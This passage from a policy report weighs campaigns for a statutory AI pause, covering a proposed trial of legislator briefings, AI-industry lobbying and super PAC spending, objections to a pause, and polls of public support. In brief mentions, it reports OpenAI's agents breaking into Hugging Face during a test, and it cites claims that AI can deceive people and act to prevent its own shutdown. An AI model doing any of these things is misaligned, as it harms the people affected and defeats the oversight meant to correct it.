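ControlAI could find out for itself, preferably with independent researchers in charge of the data. It cannot brief every legislator at once, so it already has to put them in some order, and letting a lottery choose the order would cost it very little. The study could run as follows:

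1. Invite every legislator who has not signed, and record who accepts.
2. Before any briefing, ask those who accept a few questions, such as how likely they think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe and which policies they would support.
3. Draw lots. Half get the briefing within two weeks and the rest after four months.
4. Send both halves the same statement on the same day, with the same request to sign.
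5. After three months, ask the questions again and compare signatures, speeches, parliamentary questions, sponsorships and votes.

The email in the fourth step separates the effect of briefing legislators from the effect of asking them to sign. In the invented example above, 40% of the waiting half and 48% of the briefed half would sign, revealing the true effect of 8 points. News would reach both halves equally, so another event like the one involving Hugging Face could not be mistaken for an effect of the briefings. Whoever codes the speeches should not know which half a legislator was in.

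A third group of legislators could hear the same two people give a talk of the same length about AI's benefits for public services. Comparing their responses with those of legislators who received the real briefing would show whether the warning matters, or whether a pleasant visit and an explanation of any kind are enough to get legislators to sign.

If legislators still waiting for a briefing talk to briefed colleagues and copy their positions, both halves will shift and the study will underestimate the effect of the briefings. The researchers could instead randomly select whole groups to brief, such as MPs of one party from one region, and leave some members of the chosen groups unbriefed. Comparing those members with the waiting groups would show how far support spreads, and would directly test García Martínez's account of the campaign's growth.

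The harder obstacle is size. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each half needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

legislators, where p is the average share who sign and d is the difference to detect. For the invented example, p is 0.44 and d is 0.08, so each half needs about 620 people. The House of Commons has 650 members in total, and most of them will not accept a meeting. Had ControlAI drawn lots for its first 150 briefings, with 75 in each half, it could have reliably detected only an effect of about 23 points or more.

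There are two ways round this. One is to follow Zelizer, who got many observations from each legislator by covering several bills. Campaigners could brief each legislator on one AI proposal chosen at random from, say, a shutdown power, a reporting law, a licensing scheme and a ban, then see whether legislators favoured the proposal they had heard about. That would test whether briefings change views on particular policies, but not whether they make legislators more worried about AI in general. The other way is to run the full study in American state legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members, many with as little staff support as a British MP. Even there, a trial with 620 legislators in each half would require more than 1,200 meetings once the waiting half had been briefed, about nine times as many first briefings as García Martínez gave in her first year and a half.

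## The lobbying and the arguments against a pause

Campaigners for a pause are a very small part of the AI lobby. AI developers, chip makers and investors employ far more lobbyists, few of whom want a halt. Before September 2026, these companies and investors had little reason to lobby against a pause, because there was no serious bill for one. They have mostly worked to keep regulation light, stop American states from writing their own rules and get data centres built, but they could use the same contacts just as effectively to oppose a pause.

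### Who meets ministers in Britain

British government departments publish lists of the outside organisations their ministers have met. Using these lists, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI between October 2024 and December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the lead department, held 314 of them, about five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total. ControlAI had none there and about one elsewhere in government.

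The counts do not quite match. A ratio of 8.7 to 1 and 28 outside voices imply about 244 meetings with industry, or 272 in total, so the ratio must exclude some of the 314 meetings or be based on a slightly different count. The writers are also close to ControlAI. But the underlying lists are public, and no plausible correction would make the two sides even.

The 530 meetings cannot be compared directly with the 160 or so that ControlAI reports with legislators. Ministers have to disclose whom they meet and backbenchers do not, so nobody knows how many backbenchers Google has briefed. The 530 also cover every subject connected with AI, so a meeting about a new data centre counts the same as one in which a company argued against regulation. As lgonza acknowledges, meeting companies is part of a minister's job. The register of consultant lobbyists is also incomplete, because it omits companies'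 own staff. It shows 12 AI organisations with hired firms, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon with three each and Google with two.

Meetings with ministers are the closer comparison. The industry has had hundreds, and ControlAI has had one. The difference matters because backbenchers can introduce a ban, but the government decides whether it gets enough time to pass.

### What companies spend in Washington

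American lobbyists must report what they spend and which subjects they lobby on every quarter. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest figure yet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, gave a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's different accounting method. That would make the three figures hard to compare but would not raise their sum, so the lower total is safer.

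Nvidia's lobbying spending has risen most steeply, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, Infobae reports. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in that half-year. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

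Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 people briefing Congress that spring. Many of the 307 presumably spend most of their time on taxes, privacy or competition law. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025. That count may also overstate the effort devoted to AI, because it included anyone with a single mention of AI that year.

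Estimates of the whole market are rougher still. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for the last quarter. The two analyses therefore probably counted different things, though both found rapid growth.

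Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that this lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support. But the companies' aims vary. Anthropic has lobbied for export controls and on safety standards, while OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter on safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, among other subjects. The spending on elections shows that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was exaggerating when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability.

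### Super PACs on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. It has one arm for each party, and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for the national rulebook, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. One of the two men who run it is also a Fairshake spokesman, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported. Leading the Future's advertisements often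 leave out AI and discuss immigration or the economy instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The network supports stronger safeguards and states' freedom to legislate, and much of its money comes from Anthropic.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
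| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25M each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25M | Anthropic, about $40M |
| Raised | More than $75M by October 2026 | About $80M before the election |
| Spent on candidates for Congress, from filings to 20 October | About $34M | About $39M, including allied groups |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54M | More than $63M, by its own count |

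The figures for Leading the Future's donors come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Public First's income comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The figure for spending on candidates is CNBC's, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The final totals, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are higher partly because the networks also spent on other things, such as the $2 million Leading the Future put into the Florida governor's race.

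Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Much of the difference was probably pledges. Newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* reported a figure of more than $75 million, which almost exactly matches what the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman households gave. The Brockmans dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

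Public First also has a transparency problem, because it has received millions from undisclosed donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff while other donors' money pays for advertisements.

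Neither network wants a pause, but their biggest fight matters to any legislator considering sponsoring one, because it shows that even a disclosure law can attract well-funded opposition. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress because he co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

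### Whether money buys meetings

Sledge found that by the autumn, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who hardly needed its help to win. Such spending is unlikely to change who sits in Congress, but it could be a sensible way to get to know the winners.

An experiment supports the idea that donors get better access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The requests to 64 offices, chosen at random, described the members as donors, while the requests to the other 127 described them only as constituents.

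Of the 64 offices that knew about the donations, 12 (18.8%) offered a member of Congress or a senior aide, compared with 7 of the 127 (5.5%) that didn't know. The gap is about 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 24, so donations clearly helped, but by how much is uncertain.

Kalla and Broockman measured access rather than votes, and their visitors were ordinary donors, not billionaires with a super PAC. The result is still discouraging for pause campaigners. ControlAI has no donations to mention when it approaches offices, and in Washington it has mostly met staff. Companies whose backers have spent millions on elections are likely to meet more senior people from the start. Access also helps opponents of regulation more, because they need fewer votes. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without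 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators are enough to block it.

### What the developers ask for

Some of the companies that lobby against strict rules also say that AI is moving too fast. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. He committed Anthropic to the independent evaluators regardless of what others did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment.

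None of this would stop Heron, the hypothetical model in the middle of its training run. Endorsing a letter binds nobody. An evaluator inside the company might find something alarming about Heron, but the company would still decide what to do about it. Coordinated pacing might delay Heron as long as every competitor kept its word. OpenAI's mandatory rules come closest to a statutory pause because breaking them would be illegal, but they govern how Heron is built, so a developer who followed them could keep building it.

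The White House accord of 29 September has even less force, because a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no penalty. Infobae reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board oversight and external audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. In a post that RedState, a conservative website, reprinted, he argued that their two companies were the frontier of AI development and needed nobody's permission. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote. He added that they already had commercial reasons to be cautious, since a model that enabled a serious cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits.

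Sacks is right that either company could slow down tomorrow. But if the two are a duopoly, whichever slows down first gives the other the lead, and antitrust law restricts the kind of agreement they would need to slow down together. A statutory pause would solve this by binding both at once. His argument is therefore stronger against the companies' request for an exemption than against legislation.

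### The president's position

Trump opposes slowing AI down. According to Common Dreams, he told the United Nations in September that "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," speaking of superintelligence. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He seemed to mean AI in general, which he renamed "super intelligence" in the same speech. Either way, he would almost certainly veto a pause, and his term runs until January 2029.

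In June 2026, the Trump administration moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS. Officials willing to hold back one product for a specific reason might accept a narrow standby power more readily than a general pause, though Trump has not offered to support such a power.

### If China did not stop

Sacks wrote in the same post that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement". If so, an American pause could give China the lead, and the world would still get superintelligence, but on Chinese terms. Leading the Future made a similar argument even against the RAISE Act, claiming the act would "open the door for China to win the global race".

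A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that without a pause an American company would certainly build superintelligence first. Let *r* be the chance that such a system escapes human control, whoever builds it, and *q* the chance that China builds one while the United States is paused. Let *c* be the harm from a superintelligence under Chinese control, as a share of the harm from one that nobody controls. If an American superintelligence under control would do no harm, pausing is the better choice when

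q × (r + (1 − r) × c) < r

If *c* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.1, pausing is better only when the chance that China goes ahead is below about 27%. If *r* is 0.5, that threshold rises to about 77%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be controllable should therefore worry most about China, while someone who thinks it probably wouldn't be should worry most about building it at all. They could disagree about a pause even if they agreed about China's intentions.

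The best reply to Sacks is that *q* depends partly on American policy, because Chinese developers want American chips. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the main model. But a government that considered the race decisive would have had reason to refuse those sales, and it could tighten export controls during a pause. China would still have the chips it makes and those it already owns, so *q* would fall but not to zero. A pause that took effect only once China agreed to a similar one would answer Sacks's objection more fully, but it would give Beijing a veto.

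### Medicine and science

Marc Andreessen made the argument about lost benefits most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei was more specific about the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), suggesting that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. On that view, a pause would make treatments arrive too late for some people with cancer or dementia.

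About 60 million people die each year. If delaying AI by a year caused even a tenth as many deaths, that would be 6 million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 1,400. That is a small reduction, and the calculation leaves out future generations. But Andreessen could fairly question whether a year's pause would reduce the risk at all. If researchers made no progress on controlling AI during that year, the 6 million deaths would bring no benefit.

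Campaigners also reply that medicine does not need superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its developers a share of a Nobel prize, used less than a thousandth of the computation that would trigger the American pause. New drugs still need years of trials, however quickly a computer designs them. This argument supports ControlAI's draft better than the Sanders bill, because the bill would pause every large general model, including any that biologists rely on. An exemption for medical work would help, but developers could then describe almost any large model as medical.

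### Enforcement and the power it would need

RedState objects to a worldwide ban on the grounds that the US Senate has no authority over other countries. The objection is stronger than the website makes it, because a ban would be hard to verify when chips can go unregistered and research can leave no trace.

Enforcement at home would be easier, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, in huge data centres that are easy to spot. The government's intervention over Fable suggests that Washington can stop a large developer when it wants to. But holding back a launch is easier than detecting a secret training run, and the harder a pause is to enforce, the more intrusive a government would have to be.

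Some critics object that a pause would concentrate power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping advanced AI in a few approved hands requires heavy surveillance and leaves society more fragile, since fewer people can build defences or spot problems. They prefer making society more resilient to misuse and accidents. The American bill's charters lend the objection some support. After the pause, companies that could afford the lawyers and reviews would have an advantage over newcomers, and officials could favour companies they liked.

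Presidents do take sides in corporate affairs. In November 2026, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and it did so within days. An administration that could also grant or withhold permission to build AI would have far more leverage.

Sanders answers that power is already concentrated. "We cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules," he said when he introduced the bill. A company that controlled a superintelligence would also have more power than any licensing department. This reply is strongest for a flat ban, under which officials can't favour anyone because nobody gets permission. It is weakest for the bill's permanent department, which would need fixed criteria, published decisions and a right of appeal to help prevent favouritism.

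### A danger too remote or vague

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the premise. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly, and they consider superintelligence too poorly defined to guide policy. A legislature that acts on the premise may impose burdens to prevent something that cannot happen, and may neglect fraud, job losses and other harms that already exist.

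Supporters can answer that if superintelligence is impossible, banning it would do almost no harm, because no one could break the law by building it. This is a good defense of a narrow ban, but both bills work mainly through their clauses on precursors, which would burden developers whether or not superintelligence is possible. Slow adoption also doesn't settle how quickly the technology is advancing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any business had adopted them. Incidents like this make it harder to argue that legislators should wait, but they support rules on testing and containment at least as well as they support a ban on superintelligence.

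### Who pays for the campaigns

RedState also attacks ControlAI's funding. It repeats claims by the writer Sayer Ji that the group's only publicly named funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round and is an observer on its board. RedState concludes from this, and from donations by Anthropic's employees, that powerful AI industry lobbyists want the Sanders bill.

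That conclusion doesn't follow, because a ban would forbid what the leading companies are trying to build, and an investor in Anthropic would stand to lose a great deal of money. Ji also claims that ControlAI drafted the American bill, but his source, TIME, said that the group wrote the British bill and "consulted" on the American one. RedState notes that Anthropic's employees gave $49,000 in 2025–26 to Ted Lieu, the author of the AI Kill Switch Act, making them his second-largest source of donations. But Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began briefing anyone, so his concern came before those donations.

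A better criticism is that several groups that appear independent depend on the same few rich people. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has supported ControlAI, and Vitalik Buterin gave money to the institute and MIRI. If two or three donors lost interest, the campaign could shrink quickly. A legislator who hears the same warning from three organisations may also assume it has broader backing than it does.

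The institute has described Buterin's gift as unconditional. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, where subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists. PauseAI depends on volunteers. These supporters are real people, though ControlAI's paid staff recruited many of them and supplied the wording of the emails. Leading the Future, which opposes the campaigns, depends on rich donors at least as heavily as they do. The simplest way for the campaigns to answer the criticism would be to publish a full list of their large donors and the amounts they gave.

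## What surveys find about public support

Campaigners for a pause have far less money than the AI industry, but public opinion is largely on their side. In most American polls since mid-2025, around two-thirds of people have said AI is moving too fast or that they want some of it halted. Support for a permanent ban is harder to measure because it depends heavily on which other options the pollster offers.

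### From safety rules to a permanent ban

Rules that slow AI down only as a side effect have the most support. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% said it should, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in this answer, since it is a think tank that former Google CEO Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. But the question did not name any rules, so someone who only wants companies to protect their medical records would answer it the same way as someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

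More general questions about regulation get similar results. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 48% of Americans wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% wanted somewhat more, and 4% wanted less. García Martínez reports that a YouGov poll for ControlAI in Britain found 79% support for a national AI regulator and 87% for making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The proof requirement would still let a company finish training Heron, the hypothetical model, but not release it without proof.

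Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71% said so (YouGov, 2026), and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% in October (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But a person could think AI is moving too fast and still not want the government to do anything.

Two polls asked more directly about slowing down. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully and 2 in 10 preferred to move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States needed AI to compete, and needed to develop it faster than China. Slowing AI down while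 still developing it faster than China is difficult unless China slows down too.

The polling company Verasight asked the clearest question about a temporary pause, in a survey it paid for itself in the summer of 2025. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of respondents favoured pausing work on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. More than half of those supporters felt strongly, while only 5% of all respondents were strongly opposed. The pause in the Sanders bill would end on much the same condition.

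The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a figure of 64% for two separate questions. When asked to rate several approaches to advanced AI, 64% supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. When asked to pick a position on superhuman AI, 64% said either that nobody should build it before it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever build it.

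That second 64% combines two different views. According to pollster Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would allow it after proof of safety. For AI that equals human experts, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is safe.

The conditional prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence fits the views of the whole 64%, while ControlAI's open-ended ban appears to fit the views of only the 30%.

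A year later, a much tougher proposal seemed to do better. Common Dreams reported that when the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described the Sanders bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. The question covered both the temporary pause on advanced AI and the permanent ban on superintelligence, so it is unclear how many supporters wanted only the pause. It also offered no intermediate option, such as a ban that ends when superintelligence is safe. Respondents answered after the Hugging Face attack, which may have raised support for any kind of halt. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* did offer an alternative, and likely voters preferred required safety standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%.

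In the British poll for ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, TIME reported in February 2025, and 87% wanted proof of safety before release. The British government has refused to outlaw such AI.

Far fewer people oppose AI as such. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey published in June 2026 but conducted in October 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026. About 27% of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 50% disagreed, and 61% supported research involving AI. The survey had introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, so respondents probably had familiar products in mind. FLI's interviews took place only days earlier, and together the two surveys suggest that many Americans would halt superhuman AI but welcome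 the ordinary kind.

The table runs from the mildest request to the strongest. Only the words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| Poll and funder | Date and country | Sample | Request or statement | For (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project | 2025, US | – | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80 | 9 | 11 |
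| YouGov for ControlAI, reported by García Martínez | Early 2025, Britain | – | Make developers prove systems safe before release | 87 | – | – |
| YouGov for The Economist | May 2026, US | 1,549 | AI is moving "too fast" | 71 | 27 about right, 2 too slow | – |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times | October 2026, US | – | AI is developing "too fast" | 64 | 27 about right, 8 too slow | – |
| Verasight, self-funded | July–August 2025, US | 1,509 | "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" | 67 | 16 | 17 |
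| Bryson Gillette for FLI | September–October 2025, US | 2,000 | "Immediate pause until safety is proven" | 64 | – | – |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI | September–October 2025, US | 2,000 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or never | 64 | 16 | 20, including 16 with mixed views |
| Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | September 2026, US | 1,300+ | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68 | 25 | 7 |
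| Eom and colleagues, funded by their university and foundations | October 2025, US | 2,519 | "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 27 | 50 | 24 neutral |

Support barely falls between slower development and the Sanders bill, even though the bill would require far more. One explanation is that most Americans really would accept a ban. Another is that many people approve of anything that sounds cautious. FLI's survey offers some evidence for the second explanation. Respondents could back as many approaches as they liked, and "Regulation like software" ranked above the immediate pause, so it must have had at least 64% support too. At least 28% of respondents therefore backed both, although software is one of the less regulated products people buy.

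### Differences between the parties

Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans support most of these requests. But the gap between the two main parties ranges from 9 to about 25 points, depending on the question.

| Question | Date | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI slows (Vigers and Lall) | 2025 | 88 | 79 | 79 | 9 |
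| AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | May 2026 | 77 | 69 | 68 | 9 |
| Support the Sanders bill (Common Dreams) | September 2026 | 72 | 70 | 63 | 9 |
| AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times) | October 2026 | About 75 | – | About 50 | About 25 |

The Sanders bill polled surprisingly well among Republicans, given that its sponsors are a democratic socialist and a progressive Democrat. Common Dreams does not say whether the survey question named them. If it did not, Republican support would probably drop once opponents began calling it the Sanders bill.

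Partisan gaps are also large when a question asks people to judge the government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in February–March 2026, and again in June–July, whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Its topline report gives the share answering "too little" as 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in the first survey, and 80% and 58% in the second. Republicans who like President Trump may hesitate to say that his administration has done too little, whatever they think of AI.

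That cannot explain the October result, because AP-NORC asked about AI, not the government. The gap was 9 points in YouGov's May poll, which asked nearly the same question. Between the two polls, Trump promoted AI at the United Nations and called warnings about it a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Republicans may have followed his lead, but the two polls used different methods, and Annenberg's repeated question showed no widening up to July. To settle it, a pollster would have to ask voters the same question before and after Trump's speeches.

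Democrats and Republicans answered similarly when Eom and colleagues asked how risky AI would be for society. On a five-point scale, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose one of the top two levels. The parties seem to disagree less about the danger than about who should respond to it and how.

Democrats and Republicans differ most clearly on international agreements. In a poll of 15–18 May, Fox News (2026) found voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The sponsors of both superintelligence bills ultimately want a treaty, so they will need Republican voters to accept the part of the plan those voters like least.

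### Age, sex and experience with AI

Polls differ on whether older or younger Americans are more wary of AI. In YouGov's May survey, 79% of Americans aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also found that older voters were more likely to think so. But in the Fox survey of December 2025, voters under 30 were more in favor of a careful approach than those over 65, and AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over.

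This may be partly because young adults' opinion of AI has worsened quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a series of surveys with Bentley University, reports that 47% of adults under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young people also have more of their careers ahead of them, and 60% of under-30s told YouGov in May that they were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on.

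Women are more cautious than men in every survey here that reports the difference. In FLI's survey, women made up 55% of those who would not develop superhuman AI now, and men made up 66% of those who would go ahead. If half the sample were women, about 70% of women and 58% of men would hold the cautious view, a majority of both groups.

People who use AI a lot are somewhat less worried about it, but most still think the government has done too little to regulate it. Annenberg found in the summer of 2026 that 63% of heavy users held this view, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

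FLI's pollster also scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72% opposed building superhuman AI now or ever, compared with 49% of low scorers. FLI concludes that people who know more want tighter safeguards. However, the score partly measures agreement with FLI's case, because the test gave points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Experiments support both claims to some extent, but people who believe them are more likely to fear superhuman AI.

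By contrast, people who described themselves as advanced or expert users leaned toward continuing development. They made up 36% of those willing to proceed with superhuman AI, and 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Some people in these groups may understand the technology better than the public does, but many also earn their living from it.

The low scorers' answers are the hardest to interpret, because an immediate pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Some must have backed both, or come close to it, and a legislator would be unwise to count them as firm supporters of either.

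### What has changed since 2023

Only polls that repeat the same question can show whether opinion is moving, and they show less movement than the news of 2026 would suggest. Campaigners sometimes instead compare polls by different companies to argue that opinion is moving their way.

Annenberg's survey is the most careful, because 1,241 people answered it both times. The share saying that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7). The second survey ended on 19 July, just as news of the Hugging Face attack was coming out, which was too early to measure how people reacted to the attack.

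Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. This increase also came before the summer's incidents.

Gallup's series goes back furthest, and its trend is the least useful to campaigners. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level. Americans have become slightly more pessimistic about jobs, with 79% now expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 75% in 2023.

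Opinion probably did not change between YouGov's early May poll and the one that ended on 1 June, although the share answering "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% (YouGov, 2026). The answers to the first poll add up to 100% and those to the second to only 88%, presumably because 12% gave no opinion the second time. Among people who did give one, the share in the second poll was 74% (65 out of 88), slightly higher than in the first. The margin of error was 3.5 points for both the May poll (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and the later one (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

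None of these series includes a question about a pause or a ban, and the early polls that did are now dated. In a September 2023 YouGov survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, for example, 63% of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. FLI found a nearly identical 64% two years later, but the questions differ too much to show that opinion stayed the same.

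Public opinion can change quickly when an issue affects people locally. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. People can notice a data centre's effect on their electricity bills and the view from their homes, but most see no effects from a training run. Campaigners for a pause might gain support by working with opponents of data centres, though ControlAI has so far stayed out of that dispute.

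### AI researchers and other countries

In late 2023, researchers were much more divided than the public about the speed of AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. These answers are three years old, and many employees of AI companies have since publicly asked for a slower pace, so a new survey might have different results.

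Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of these researchers gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI leading to human extinction or something about as bad. They seem to have differed from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of AI experts with the American public found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Yet majorities of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

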